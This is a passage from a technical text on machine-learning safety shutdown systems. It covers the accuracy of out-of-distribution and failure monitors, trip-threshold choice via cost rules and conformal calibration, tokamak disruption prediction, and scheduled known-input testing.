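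The ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors. The model was wrong on only 22% and 21% of the images they rejected, respectively, compared with 38% for the OMS monitor. Passing an ODD or OOD check was therefore very weak evidence that the model was correct. The ODD monitor is still worth keeping, because designers have no evidence that the system is safe outside its ODD, even where the model happens to be right.

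In another experiment, the researchers degraded the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three severities. Degrading the images did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so they tested only the OOD and OMS monitors. The figures are again percentages of all images.

| Degradation | Severity | Model wrong | Wrong but accepted: OOD | Wrong but accepted: OMS | Wrong but accepted: both | Correct but rejected: both |
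|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Small | 28.1 | 4.3 | 21.5 | 3.3 | 58.9 |
| | Medium | 45.1 | 0.5 | 32.3 | 0.5 | 53.9 |
| | Large | 60.5 | 0 | 40.1 | 0 | 39.5 |
| Defocus blur | Small | 24.6 | 17.3 | 19.2 | 14.1 | 31.7 |
| | Medium | 42.1 | 0 | 32.7 | 0 | 57.9 |
| | Large | 61.6 | 0 | 48.6 | 0 | 38.4 |
| Fog | Small | 24.2 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 35.1 |
| | Medium | 26.1 | 6.2 | 20.4 | 5.0 | 60.2 |
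| | Large | 29.3 | 1.2 | 21.3 | 0.9 | 67.2 |
| Frosted blur | Small | 27.2 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| | Medium | 38.6 | 32.7 | 32.6 | 27.5 | 21.4 |
| | Large | 40.7 | 12.4 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 46.0 |
| Gaussian noise | Small | 31.9 | 0 | 28.0 | 0 | 67.9 |
| | Medium | 60.0 | 0 | 56.3 | 0 | 40.0 |
| | Large | 81.6 | 0 | 76.9 | 0 | 18.4 |

The OOD monitor's zeros come from cases where it rejected every image or almost every one. That is the right response when images are so noisy that the model is wrong on four out of five. In heavy fog, however, the model was still right on about 71% of the images, and the two monitors rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues accept such losses because they expect severe degradation to be rare.

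Frosted blur is more worrying. At medium severity, it raised the model's error rate from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the OOD monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same as the 19.1% it rejected before any degradation. An operator watching only the rejection rate would not have noticed that the model had become less accurate. The blur presumably left the four measured properties close to their normal values.

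The OMS monitor instead failed on severe noise, where it caught only 6% of the errors but rejected 46% of the images the model got right. This is probably because it checks the internal values for each box the model draws. If the noise hides the runway and the model draws no box, the monitor has nothing to check.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct images for use in a safety-critical system. Their OOD monitor was deliberately simple, and a more sophisticated one would probably do better, but the experiment shows that checks that look sensible can still fall far short of what such a system needs.

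### Predicting when a detector has missed someone

An empty result is just as dangerous in a robot cell or on a road, where a model that finds no people may have missed someone. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor, KGFP, to predict such misses. They ran a widely used object detector, YOLOv8, on photographs in which the positions of people were known, and labelled a photograph "unsafe" if the detector had missed anyone. They then trained KGFP to predict this label from the detector's internal values and from a description of the same photograph by DINO, a general-purpose vision model.

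KGFP reduces each of the two sources to a list of 64 numbers, u and v, and compares their directions with cosine similarity:

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Training pushes s towards 1 for safe photographs and lower for unsafe ones. The monitor accepts a photograph only if s is above a threshold, which was 0.843 in the main test. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost certain to score far below this, so the monitor should reject meaningless inputs. This resembles run-permission logic, because the monitor accepts the detector's answer only when there is positive evidence for doing so.

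Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of safe photographs. They tested it on 2,693 ordinary photographs with 10,777 marked people, and on pictures from six unfamiliar domains: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. They compared KGFP with three detectors of unfamiliarity that used the internal values of YOLOv8:

- **KNN** measured the distance to the fifth-nearest training example.
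- **ViM** measured how much of an input's features lay outside the 100 main directions of variation in the training data, which is close to the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder.
- **GRAM** set limits on how strongly pairs of activations occurred together.

Another monitor included for comparison, DINO-MLP, learned from the same safe and unsafe labels as KGFP but used only DINO's description. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the photographs each monitor accepted.

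| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average of the six unfamiliar domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| GRAM | 65.4 | 67.8 | 29.8 |
| KNN | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 67.3 | 32.4 |
| DINO-MLP | 69.1 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photographs, the detectors of unfamiliarity could barely tell unsafe photographs from safe ones. The AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen unsafe photograph a more alarming score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 50%. KGFP scored 92.9%, while the other three monitors scored between 52.5% and 54.3%. The people YOLOv8 misses in ordinary photographs may be small or partly hidden, but the photographs themselves are familiar.

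KGFP had an advantage over GRAM, KNN and ViM because it learned from examples of failure, while they learned only from safe photographs. Its gain over DINO-MLP came mainly from combining both sources. Its angular comparison seems to matter less. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a small conventional network, the result fell only from 84.5% to 83.7%.

Every monitor still had serious trouble with unfamiliar pictures. KGFP had the best average, but YOLOv8 still missed about two-thirds of the people in the pictures KGFP accepted. The paper's conclusion claims a recall of 85% on "both" ordinary and novel images, which its results contradict. Detectors of unfamiliarity did better than KGFP in two domains. ViM beat it on sketches (34.1% against 29.5%), and KNN beat it on handmade objects (38.5% against 37.0%). Unfamiliarity therefore does carry some information about errors when pictures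 look very different from the training data.

Monitors that learn from failures also depend on training examples of the right kind of failure. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) examined a learned robot controller in simulation. The controller completed 57 of 100 tasks with a clear view and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. A simple monitor trained on the controller's internal activations distinguished moments shortly before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the same monitor reached only 0.689. A check on whether the controller's actions changed under small disturbances of the image scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

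Even at 0.972, the monitor would not be a usable alarm. It gave an average of 3.32 warnings per task when nothing obstructed the view, even though the researchers had set its threshold on those same runs. They also used the same tasks and starting positions for training and testing, so the monitor would probably do worse on new ones.

### Unfamiliarity as a stand-in for error

Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, because unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using their knowledge of where each test image came from. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar data, and used two types of network. When the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, all of them on familiar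 images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The share that such a detector misses depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar one. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the perfect detector misses about 5% of the errors:

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.05

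If only 1% are unfamiliar, which seems more realistic for a factory, it misses 83%:

0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 0.83

A test set with many strange images can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be in service.

Looking for errors directly is also limited, because engineers can count a model's errors only on inputs whose correct answers they know. They cannot collect labelled examples of dangers that nobody has thought of, and those dangers are the main reason for using a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues still recommend including unfamiliar inputs in the tests. Engineers can combine the two approaches by measuring errors wherever they have labels and treating unfamiliarity as an additional warning.

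### Can a detector learn what it has never seen?

A more basic difficulty is that a detector learns only from normal data but has to recognise data from other sources. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) identify a condition that must hold for any method to learn this reliably, and use it to prove that in several settings no method can.

The tank example shows why assumptions are necessary. Suppose the training data contain no readings between 7 and 8 bar. Readings in this range may be normal but happen not to have occurred during data collection, or they may occur only when an outlet is blocked. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can use them alone to determine whether to accept a reading of 7.5 bar. If both normal operation and a blocked outlet can produce that reading, some errors would remain even with unlimited data.

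Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identified several assumptions that make detection learnable. They first strengthened the negative result by showing that detection can still be unlearnable even if normal and abnormal inputs never coincide, because abnormal inputs can lie arbitrarily close to normal ones.

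Detection does become learnable if every abnormal input is more than some known distance τ from every normal one. A nearest-neighbour detector can then accept an input only if it lies within τ of a normal training example, so it never accepts an abnormal input. It may reject normal inputs at first, but this becomes rarer as the training data fill the normal region. If that region also has a limited size, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

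That number can be very large. The disruption model on the EXL-50U tokamak takes eight input signals, and dividing the range of each into only ten steps gives 100 million combinations. Real data usually occupy a small part of this space, which may be one reason detectors work better in practice than the worst-case theory suggests.

Garov and Chaudhuri's guarantee assumes a gap between normal and abnormal inputs, which is doubtful for a safety shutdown. Faults such as a dimming lamp, a clogging filter or a slow leak develop gradually from the normal state, so they leave no such gap. The guarantee therefore suits sudden changes, such as a new kind of object in front of a camera, much better than slow faults.

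### The "wrong questions" argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises detectors that rely on a classifier's features or logits, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own categories apart. The researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats, because training had not required it to distinguish them. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

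Detectors based on logits have a different problem, because they measure doubt about which known category is correct. A familiar image can produce this doubt if it shows several objects, and an unfamiliar image may not produce any. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, detectors such as the maximum softmax probability and the energy score accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

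The common remedies did not solve these problems:

- **Training on unfamiliar examples.** Teaching a network to be unsure about a set of strange images improved detection of many new objects, but cost it more than 10% of its accuracy on disturbed pictures of familiar ones.
- **An extra "anything else" category.** A network trained to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", put bottles and cans in the extra category but often failed with hamsters and mice.
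- **Ensembles and related methods.** These measure uncertainty about the model that results from limited data. As the familiar training data increase, the uncertainty shrinks, although the number of unfamiliar things in the world stays the same.
- **Larger networks.** Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, some unfamiliar images had features that no detector could have separated from those of familiar ones.

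A model of the data themselves, rather than of the categories, seems a natural alternative. Li and colleagues object that a low probability under normal conditions does not make another source likely. They use two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 for normal data and one on 2 for abnormal data. The readings 3 and −3 are equally improbable in normal operation, so a detector based on normal data gives both the same score. But the ratio of the abnormal probability to the normal one at a reading x is

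exp(2x − 2)

A reading of 3 is about 55 times more probable under abnormal conditions than under normal ones, while a reading of −3 is about 3,000 times more probable under normal conditions. Engineers can tell the two apart only if they know what the danger is. For a pressure tank, they have some of this knowledge, because they know that high pressure is the hazard.

Garov and Chaudhuri respond to such pessimism that detectors perform reasonably well on many benchmarks, perhaps because real data have helpful properties such as clear gaps. Li and colleagues acknowledge the benchmark results and find that training on many categories generally helps. Their argument is strongest against a detector that reuses a narrow classifier's features in an open-ended environment, and weaker against a separate light meter or image-sharpness test, which engineers choose for a disturbance they expect.

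Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether the system should detect a change. For example, a camera model that still works in moderate rain is more useful than a detector that flags the rain. Adding a category for unfamiliar inputs makes sense where engineers can predict what those inputs will look like, as they might in a closed factory, but less so on public roads, where each one may be different.

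### When the detector can stop the system

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is useful as a trip condition because dangerous states are rare in training data, so it can often flag them without identifying them. This gives some protection against unforeseen dangers on a machine that can stop safely. It is a drawback in a system that has to keep running, because the detector tends to withdraw the model just when the situation is difficult.

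The detector is also one more component that can fail silently. Run-permission logic handles a detector that crashes or freezes, provided that the rule requires a fresh and valid result from it:

run only if danger score < 0.7 and unfamiliarity < limit

This doesn't help when the detector runs normally and rates a strange input as familiar, as the OOD monitor did with frosted blur. A danger then goes unnoticed if the model misses it and the detector accepts the input:

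P(missed) = P(model misses) × P(detector accepts, given that the model misses)

Suppose the model misses 10% of demands, and the detector accepted 20% of unfamiliar inputs in a laboratory test. The share of demands that both miss is 2% only if the detector also accepts 20% of the demands that the model misses. If most of those demands look ordinary and the detector accepts 80% of them, the share is 8%, only slightly better than the 10% without a detector.

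This calculation also shows why designers should not weaken other protection because they have added a detector. If they raise the model's trip threshold to reduce spurious trips and rely on the detector to catch the dangers the model then misses, dangers that look familiar to the detector are more likely to go unnoticed. Like the model on the pressure tank, the detector should only be able to add a reason to stop.

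Choosing a detector that doesn't share the model's weaknesses helps more than choosing the most sophisticated one. A detector that uses the model's own features can't detect a difference that those features don't record. One that measures the raw image or uses another sensor is more likely to detect it. In the runway experiment, the monitor of image properties rejected all the severely noisy images, while the monitor of internal values missed most of the errors.

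Updating the model can disable a detector without any visible sign. Suppose a new version of the robot cell's classifier adds 5 to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities and the results of every accuracy test stay the same. But the energy score rises by 5 for every image. The image of the person under the reflective sheet now scores 6.0 instead of 1.0, which is above the threshold of 4, so the detector accepts it as familiar. Engineers therefore have to refit and retest the detector with each new version, using unfamiliar images as well as ordinary ones.

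## Where should the trip threshold be set?

Danger scores, residuals and unfamiliarity scores all need a limit at which the system trips. Lowering the limit reduces missed trips but causes more spurious ones. A better model can reduce both, but for a given model, the right limit depends on how much worse a missed trip is than an unnecessary stop.

### Weighing a miss against a spurious trip

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_trip the cost of a spurious trip and C_miss the cost of a missed one. The two possible decisions have these expected costs:

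trip: (1 − p) × C_trip

carry on: p × C_miss

Tripping is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_trip. Solving for p gives the rule:

trip if p > C_trip / (C_trip + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a spurious trip, the system should trip once the probability of danger reaches 1/101, or about 1%, even though the danger is then almost certainly not real. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, about 0.1%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Elkan, who wrote *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

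C_miss should include only the harm that a trip would have prevented. Suppose an accident does 100 times as much harm as a spurious trip, but a timely trip prevents only half of that harm. C_miss is then 50 times the harm of a spurious trip, and the threshold rises from about 1% to about 2%.

The rule also requires someone to put a price on an injury, in the same units as lost production. Safety standards avoid this by limiting how often a safety function may fail on demand. The cost rule is still a useful check on a threshold chosen another way, because every threshold implies a cost ratio. If the model's output were a true probability, the threshold of 0.7 in the pressure-tank example would be right only if a spurious trip cost about 2.3 times as much as a miss (0.7/0.3), which nobody would accept for a pressure vessel.

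### The score has to be a probability

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that danger follows in about one of every hundred cases the model scores at 1%. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that it is not enough for scores to rank cases from safer to more dangerous.

As in the earlier retraining example, a raw score depends on the mix of dangerous and harmless examples in the training data. Suppose that mix was equal, but in service only one case in 1,000 is dangerous. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, the true odds of danger are the odds implied by its score, divided by 999:

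score 0.9 → odds 9 to 1 → true odds 9/999 → probability about 0.9%

A raw score of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a true probability just below the 1% threshold, so the system should trip at about 0.91. The tank's threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a true probability of 0.23%, which is the right threshold only if a miss costs about 430 times as much as a spurious trip. So a threshold of 0.7 can be much too high or cautiously low, depending on how the engineers trained the model.

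*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a score used with a single threshold needs to be calibrated only at that threshold. Elsewhere, it only needs to rank cases in the right order. Calibration at a 1% threshold is still hard to check, because dangerous cases are rare near it. Among 1,000 cases with scores close to the threshold, engineers would expect about 10 dangerous ones if the model is calibrated, and about 20 if the true probability is 2%. A plant with one demand in ten years will never collect enough cases to tell the difference.

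The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, adds that the data must be representative and large enough. The rule is easy to misapply. For costs of 1 and 5, the documentation's own example gives a threshold of 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6.

Designers can also choose a threshold without using probabilities, by trying several on recorded data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. One example uses an early disruption predictor, now mainly of historical interest, for the European tokamak JET. In *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research*, Ferreira (2018) trained one network to estimate the probability of a disruption and another to estimate the time remaining. The system raised an alarm when the probability was high enough and the time short enough. The table gives recalculated results for three of his settings, tested on 980 pulses (JET's term for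 discharges), with costs in units of one false alarm.

| Alarm condition | False alarms (share of harmless pulses) | Missed (share of disruptions) | Cost per 100 pulses if a miss costs 1 | Cost per 100 pulses if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ≥ 0.95, time ≤ 0.5 s | 3% | 72% | 14.2 | 1,153 |
| Probability ≥ 0.85, time ≤ 1.5 s | 12% | 28% | 14.5 | 450 |
| Probability ≥ 0.80, time ≤ 2.0 s | 17% | 17% | 17.0 | 284 |

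The strictest trip condition is best by a small margin if a miss and a false trip are equally bad. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the loosest condition tested is clearly best, and an even looser one might be better.

Ferreira reported 10.1% false alarms and 4.4% missed alarms at the middle setting, both as shares of all pulses. Only about 16% of pulses disrupted, so the model missed 28% of disruptions at that setting. The strictest setting detected only 28% of disruptions but still classified 85.8% of pulses correctly, because most pulses did not disrupt and needed no alarm.

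### Small error rates add up

A shutdown system makes its decision again and again. If it checks once a second and each check has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of false alarms per day is

86,400 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.86

If the errors are independent, that means about 315 spurious trips a year. Limiting them to one a year would require an error rate of about 1 in 32 million checks. At the original rate, a system that checks every millisecond, like the one on the EXL-50U tokamak, would produce a false alarm every 100 seconds.

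Real errors tend to come in bursts. If each burst lasts ten seconds and the trip latches, the same error rate per check causes a spurious trip about every 12 days. Engineers therefore learn more from counting separate trips over weeks of normal operation than from multiplying the error rate per check by the number of checks.

Spurious trips can outnumber real ones even when they are infrequent. In a plant with one real demand every ten years, 0.86 spurious trips a day would mean more than 3,000 for each real demand, and operators would soon be tempted to bypass the system.

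The same effect makes a predictor look better in tests than it will in service. In the EXL-50U test, 42 of the 60 alarms (70%) were correct, but about a third of the discharges disrupted. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) gives a disruption rate of 3–4% for routine discharges at JET. If a predictor with the EXL-50U error rates ran on 1,000 discharges of which 35 disrupted, it would catch about 29 of them and raise about 159 false alarms, so only 15% of its alarms would be correct.

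Requiring the score to stay above the threshold for some time can reduce spurious trips. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* tested a window of 200 milliseconds. The false-alarm rate, not counting alarms close to a real instability, fell from 28.8% to 7.4% for a model that looks at one instant at a time, but only from 8.2% to 6.1% for a model that already used about a second of history. Neither missed a disruption, but both had a separate trigger based on a magnetic disturbance that often precedes one. The window delays the alarm by 200 milliseconds, which is too long for disruptions that show signs only tens of milliseconds ahead.

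The cost rule compares tripping now with never tripping, so it leaves out the option of waiting. If the system can safely wait another second, it can often make a better decision with the next measurement. The 1% threshold therefore applies most directly at the last moment when a trip would still help. Earlier, a higher threshold may be reasonable.

### Setting the threshold from past dangerous episodes

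Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, describe a way to limit missed trips that works with any score, calibrated or not. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Collect n past episodes in which the danger was real.
2. For each one, note the highest score the model gave while there was still time to act.
3. Set the threshold at the lowest of these n scores, and trip whenever the score reaches it.

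The guarantee assumes that the next dangerous episode is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every order of the n + 1 episodes is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, from lowest to highest. The system misses the new episode only if its score is the lowest of all, so

P(miss) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

With 19 past episodes, the bound is 1/20, or 5%. A bound of 1% needs 99 episodes, and 0.1% needs 999.

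A single odd episode with a very low score would force the threshold down and cause many spurious trips. Designers with more data can avoid this by using the second-lowest score, which gives a bound of 2/(n + 1). With 39 episodes, that is again 5%. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 episodes were enough in practice for a 5% limit with few false alarms. They tested the method on recorded driving data, using it to warn that another car would come too close. The share of missed dangers stayed below the calculated limit, and in many of their test settings, fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning.

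With too few episodes, the guarantee becomes useless. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning rule that uses only the ranking of the scores, and promises to miss at most a share ε, must raise false alarms in at least

1 − (n + 1)ε

of safe situations. With 9 episodes and a 5% limit, that is half of them.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 episodes that the designers might have collected. If episodes are independent, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that their particular threshold misses more than 5% of dangers. They need 59 episodes to be 95% sure that it misses no more than 5%. Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that clustering matters little to a driver who faces one serious danger in a lifetime, but that it matters to a company whose whole fleet could miss the same kind of danger on the same day.

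A change in conditions voids the guarantee, because the new episodes are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Sinha and colleagues, who used this method to calibrate the monitor on their taxiing aircraft, add a term for the change:

P(miss) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

Here δ is the share of misses that the designers choose to tolerate, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an outcome's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. If a plant changes its raw material and a fifth of its dangerous episodes are now of an entirely new kind, TV is 0.2, and a 5% bound on misses becomes 25%. Designers rarely know TV, and Sinha and colleagues accept that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions.

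They also take only one score from each run, when the perception error first exceeds the tolerance. This matters because a thousand scores from the same disruption are still only one episode. A plant with one demand in ten years would need 190 years to collect 19 episodes. Engineers could use simulated accidents instead, but the guarantee would then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

### How early the alarm has to come

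Tokamaks suit this kind of calibration better than most plants because they disrupt often, at least in experiments. But they leave very little time to respond. The warning time has to cover every step before the response takes effect, including computing the score, sending the signal, opening the valve and letting the gas reach the plasma. Ferreira used 30 milliseconds for JET, compared with 15 for EXL-50U. Koshizuka and Yaguchi use 40 milliseconds, based on the minimum activation time of the mitigation system for ITER, the large tokamak under construction in France.

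Koshizuka and Yaguchi count a late alarm as both a missed disruption and a false alarm, because the gas can't act in time. Their rules set no limit on how early an alarm can come, so one that comes a second before the disruption counts as a success. That suits a test of mitigation, but on a real machine, an alarm at the start of every discharge would end every experiment, even though it would catch every disruption.

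*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* suggests that 50–100 milliseconds of warning would be enough to end the discharge gently before damage occurs. But prediction gets harder the earlier the warning must come. On the American tokamak DIII-D, the best method at 40 milliseconds had a ranking score of 0.819, where 1 is perfect, but its score fell to 0.495 at 100 milliseconds and 0.315 at 300. Another method, which was worse at 40 milliseconds, scored 0.504 at 300. The choice of model therefore depends on how much warning the shutdown response needs, and designers should settle that before they compare models or thresholds.

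### The same deadline on three tokamaks

Koshizuka and Yaguchi tested seven prediction methods on data from DIII-D and Alcator C-Mod in the United States and EAST in China. They treated each machine separately, using 60% of its discharges for training, 10% for setting the threshold, 10% for choosing between versions of a model and 20% for the final test.

Temporal label smoothing (TLS) did best on two of the machines. Most predictors learn from labels that jump from "safe" to "dangerous" at a fixed time before the disruption, although the plasma doesn't change abruptly at that time. With TLS, the label rises gradually. On DIII-D, for example, it stays at 0 until 120 milliseconds before the disruption, then climbs to 1 at 40 milliseconds. The resulting score isn't the probability of a disruption within any fixed time, so the cost rule doesn't apply to it directly.

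Koshizuka and Yaguchi instead chose thresholds that would raise an alarm in about 1% of harmless discharges. Because discharges are short, this still permits many alarms. On DIII-D, the harmless discharges in the test lasted about four seconds on average, so the 1% limit allowed up to 220 alarms in 24 hours of plasma, or one every six and a half minutes. Over the same amount of plasma time, it allowed up to 126 on EAST and 1,300 on C-Mod. An experiment can tolerate this because it takes a long time to accumulate 24 hours of plasma, but a power plant that ran continuously could not.

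The table gives the best method on each machine, with results averaged over three training runs.

| Machine | Discharges (share that disrupted) | Best method | Disruptions caught in time | Alarms that were correct | F1 | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | 4,510 (21.6%) | Random forest | 29% | 32% | 0.308 | 0.722 |
| DIII-D | 8,608 (14.5%) | TLS | 41% | 37% | 0.384 | 0.819 |
| EAST | 14,347 (31.4%) | TLS | 76% | 82% | 0.781 | 0.975 |

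A random forest combines the votes of many simple decision trees. On C-Mod, its lead over TLS was too small to be reliable. On both American machines, even the best method missed more than half of the disruptions, so neither method could serve as the only protection at these thresholds.

The thresholds didn't always keep false alarms within the limit either. On C-Mod, the random forest's false-alarm rate was 4,647 per 24 hours, more than three times the limit. That rate is imprecise because it is extrapolated from only about 22 alarms in seven minutes of harmless plasma.

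A different caveat applies to the EAST results, because that database has a new measurement only every 100 milliseconds and the researchers filled the gaps with the last value. At the 40-millisecond deadline, the model could therefore be using readings taken up to 140 milliseconds before the disruption. The good result on EAST despite this delay suggests that its disruptions often show early signs.

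### A stable ranking with unstable alarms

The averages don't show how widely results varied between training runs. The three runs of TLS on DIII-D used the same data and settings and differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values. Their F1 scores were 0.098, 0.441 and 0.613, while their ranking scores ranged only from 0.773 to 0.865.

F1 measures the alarms at one fixed threshold. It combines the share of disruptions caught in time with the share of alarms that were correct:

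F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed disruptions)

The EXL-50U test, with 42 correct alarms, 18 false ones and 9 misses, would have an F1 of 84/111, or 0.76.

The ranking score doesn't depend on any one threshold. Koshizuka and Yaguchi gave each disruptive discharge the highest score it reached before the deadline, and each harmless discharge its highest score overall. For every possible threshold, they plotted the share of alarms that were correct against the share of disruptions caught. The ranking score is the area under this curve. It is 1 if every disruptive discharge scores higher than every harmless one. On DIII-D, a random order would give about 0.15, the share of discharges that disrupted.

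All three runs therefore ranked the discharges fairly well, but the threshold produced useful alarms in only two of them. One reason is that very few discharges determine a 1% threshold. The calibration data for DIII-D contained 664 harmless discharges, so the threshold depended on the seven or so with the highest scores. Suppose these all score below 0.3 in one run, while three disruptions score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.3 catches all three disruptions. If another run gives a few strange but harmless discharges a score of 0.65, the threshold rises to that level and the system catches only one disruption, although the ranking has hardly changed.

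To test this, Koshizuka and Yaguchi drew 1,000 new calibration sets from the same discharges, without retraining the models. The F1 of TLS on DIII-D, averaged over the three runs, mostly stayed between 0.288 and 0.526. The choice of calibration data therefore explains some of the variation, but probably not all of it.

Their way of counting also exaggerates the problem for a shutdown system. If a score repeatedly crosses the threshold, each crossing counts as another false alarm, whereas a latched trip would end the discharge at the first one. When the researchers counted each discharge only once, the F1 of the random forest on DIII-D rose from 0.311 to 0.423.

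A good ranking score shows that a good threshold exists, but engineers may not find it with a small calibration set. A laboratory that trained the model once and got the third run would have reported an F1 of 0.613, but the next retraining might have given 0.098. Engineers should therefore set and test the threshold again for each trained model they install. Using more harmless discharges for calibration would also help, and these are easy to collect.

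Designers could instead limit the share of disruptions missed, using the method of Luo and colleagues. The calibration data for DIII-D included 116 disruptions, so a threshold at the fifth-lowest score would limit misses to 5/117, or about 4%. But at the threshold for about 1% false alarms, TLS missed 59% of disruptions on average, so limiting misses to 4% would cause far more false alarms. A threshold can guarantee a low rate of either misses or false alarms, but the rate of the other then depends on how good the model is.

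### When the machine changes

A new machine has no past episodes, and on a large one like ITER, each disruption could cause lasting damage. Ai, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated this situation in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak*. They trained an autoencoder on data from J-TEXT, a small Chinese tokamak, and applied it to 350 discharges from EAST in chronological order, as if EAST were new. The system tripped when the reconstruction error passed a threshold. After every discharge, they retrained the model with more weight on recent data.

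One study of disruption prediction found that after a large change in how the machine operated, the reconstruction errors of normal discharges also changed. An old threshold could then be too strict or too loose even though the model still distinguished normal from dangerous discharges, so the researchers adjusted the threshold along with the model. With 20 milliseconds reserved for the gas system, the model detected 85.88% of disruptions and raised false alarms on 6.15% of harmless discharges, which was comparable to models trained on plenty of EAST data.

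The result is encouraging for the first months of a new machine. But a threshold that follows recent data can adapt to a slowly growing danger, as the running average did in the bearing example, so it needs a similar cap.

Trips also distort the data. When an alarm succeeds, the gas ends the discharge before the later signs of a disruption appear, so Ai and colleagues could use only the missed disruptions as new examples of danger. As the system improves, engineers have fewer examples for checking whether its threshold is still right.

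## How can a silent failure be found while the system is in service?

The pressure tank has only about one demand in ten years, so the first evidence that its model can no longer detect danger would probably be a missed trip. A single demand is also a weak test, because a model that misses half of all demands has a 50% chance of passing it.

If an independent pressure switch closes the valve during such a demand while the model's score is still low, engineers learn of the failure without an accident. They should therefore review every trip the switch causes. But they would still wait ten years on average for this evidence.

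Emergency shutdown valves can also fail silently. Kriescher (2025), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, explains that modern sensors and logic solvers can often detect some of their own dangerous faults, but shutdown valves typically can't. Plants therefore test the valves on a schedule, typically moving each one part of the way every six months and closing it fully once a year. A model needs a scheduled test for the same reason.

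### Feeding the system a known danger

In a known-input test, engineers feed a dangerous case through the live system and check that it produces a trip. For the tank, this takes four steps:

1. Engineers collect recorded or simulated episodes in which the pressure rose dangerously.
2. A test program substitutes one episode for the live measurements, as close to the sensors as possible.
3. The data pass through the same input checks, model, smoothing, threshold and trip logic as real measurements.
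4. The system passes only if the trip command appears before the deadline.

Checking the trip command matters because smoothing can keep even a correct score from causing a trip.

Engineers should also store the test episode's score from the day of installation. Suppose it was 0.95 then and is 0.72 now. The episode still causes a trip at a threshold of 0.7, but an unchanged model should give almost the same score for the same input, so something is wrong. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) uses this kind of comparison to study permanent faults in graphics processors, the chips that run many neural networks. Its software records the outputs of a fault-free run, then inserts one fault at a time and compares the results. Engineers could use the same method to measure what share of hardware faults their test detects.

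Some tests are quick enough to run all the time. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes a test for specialised neural-network hardware. Each time the hardware loads a block of the network's weights, it also processes four test inputs, which takes four extra clock cycles. The test misses some faults, mainly because the fixed weights never activate some paths inside the multipliers.

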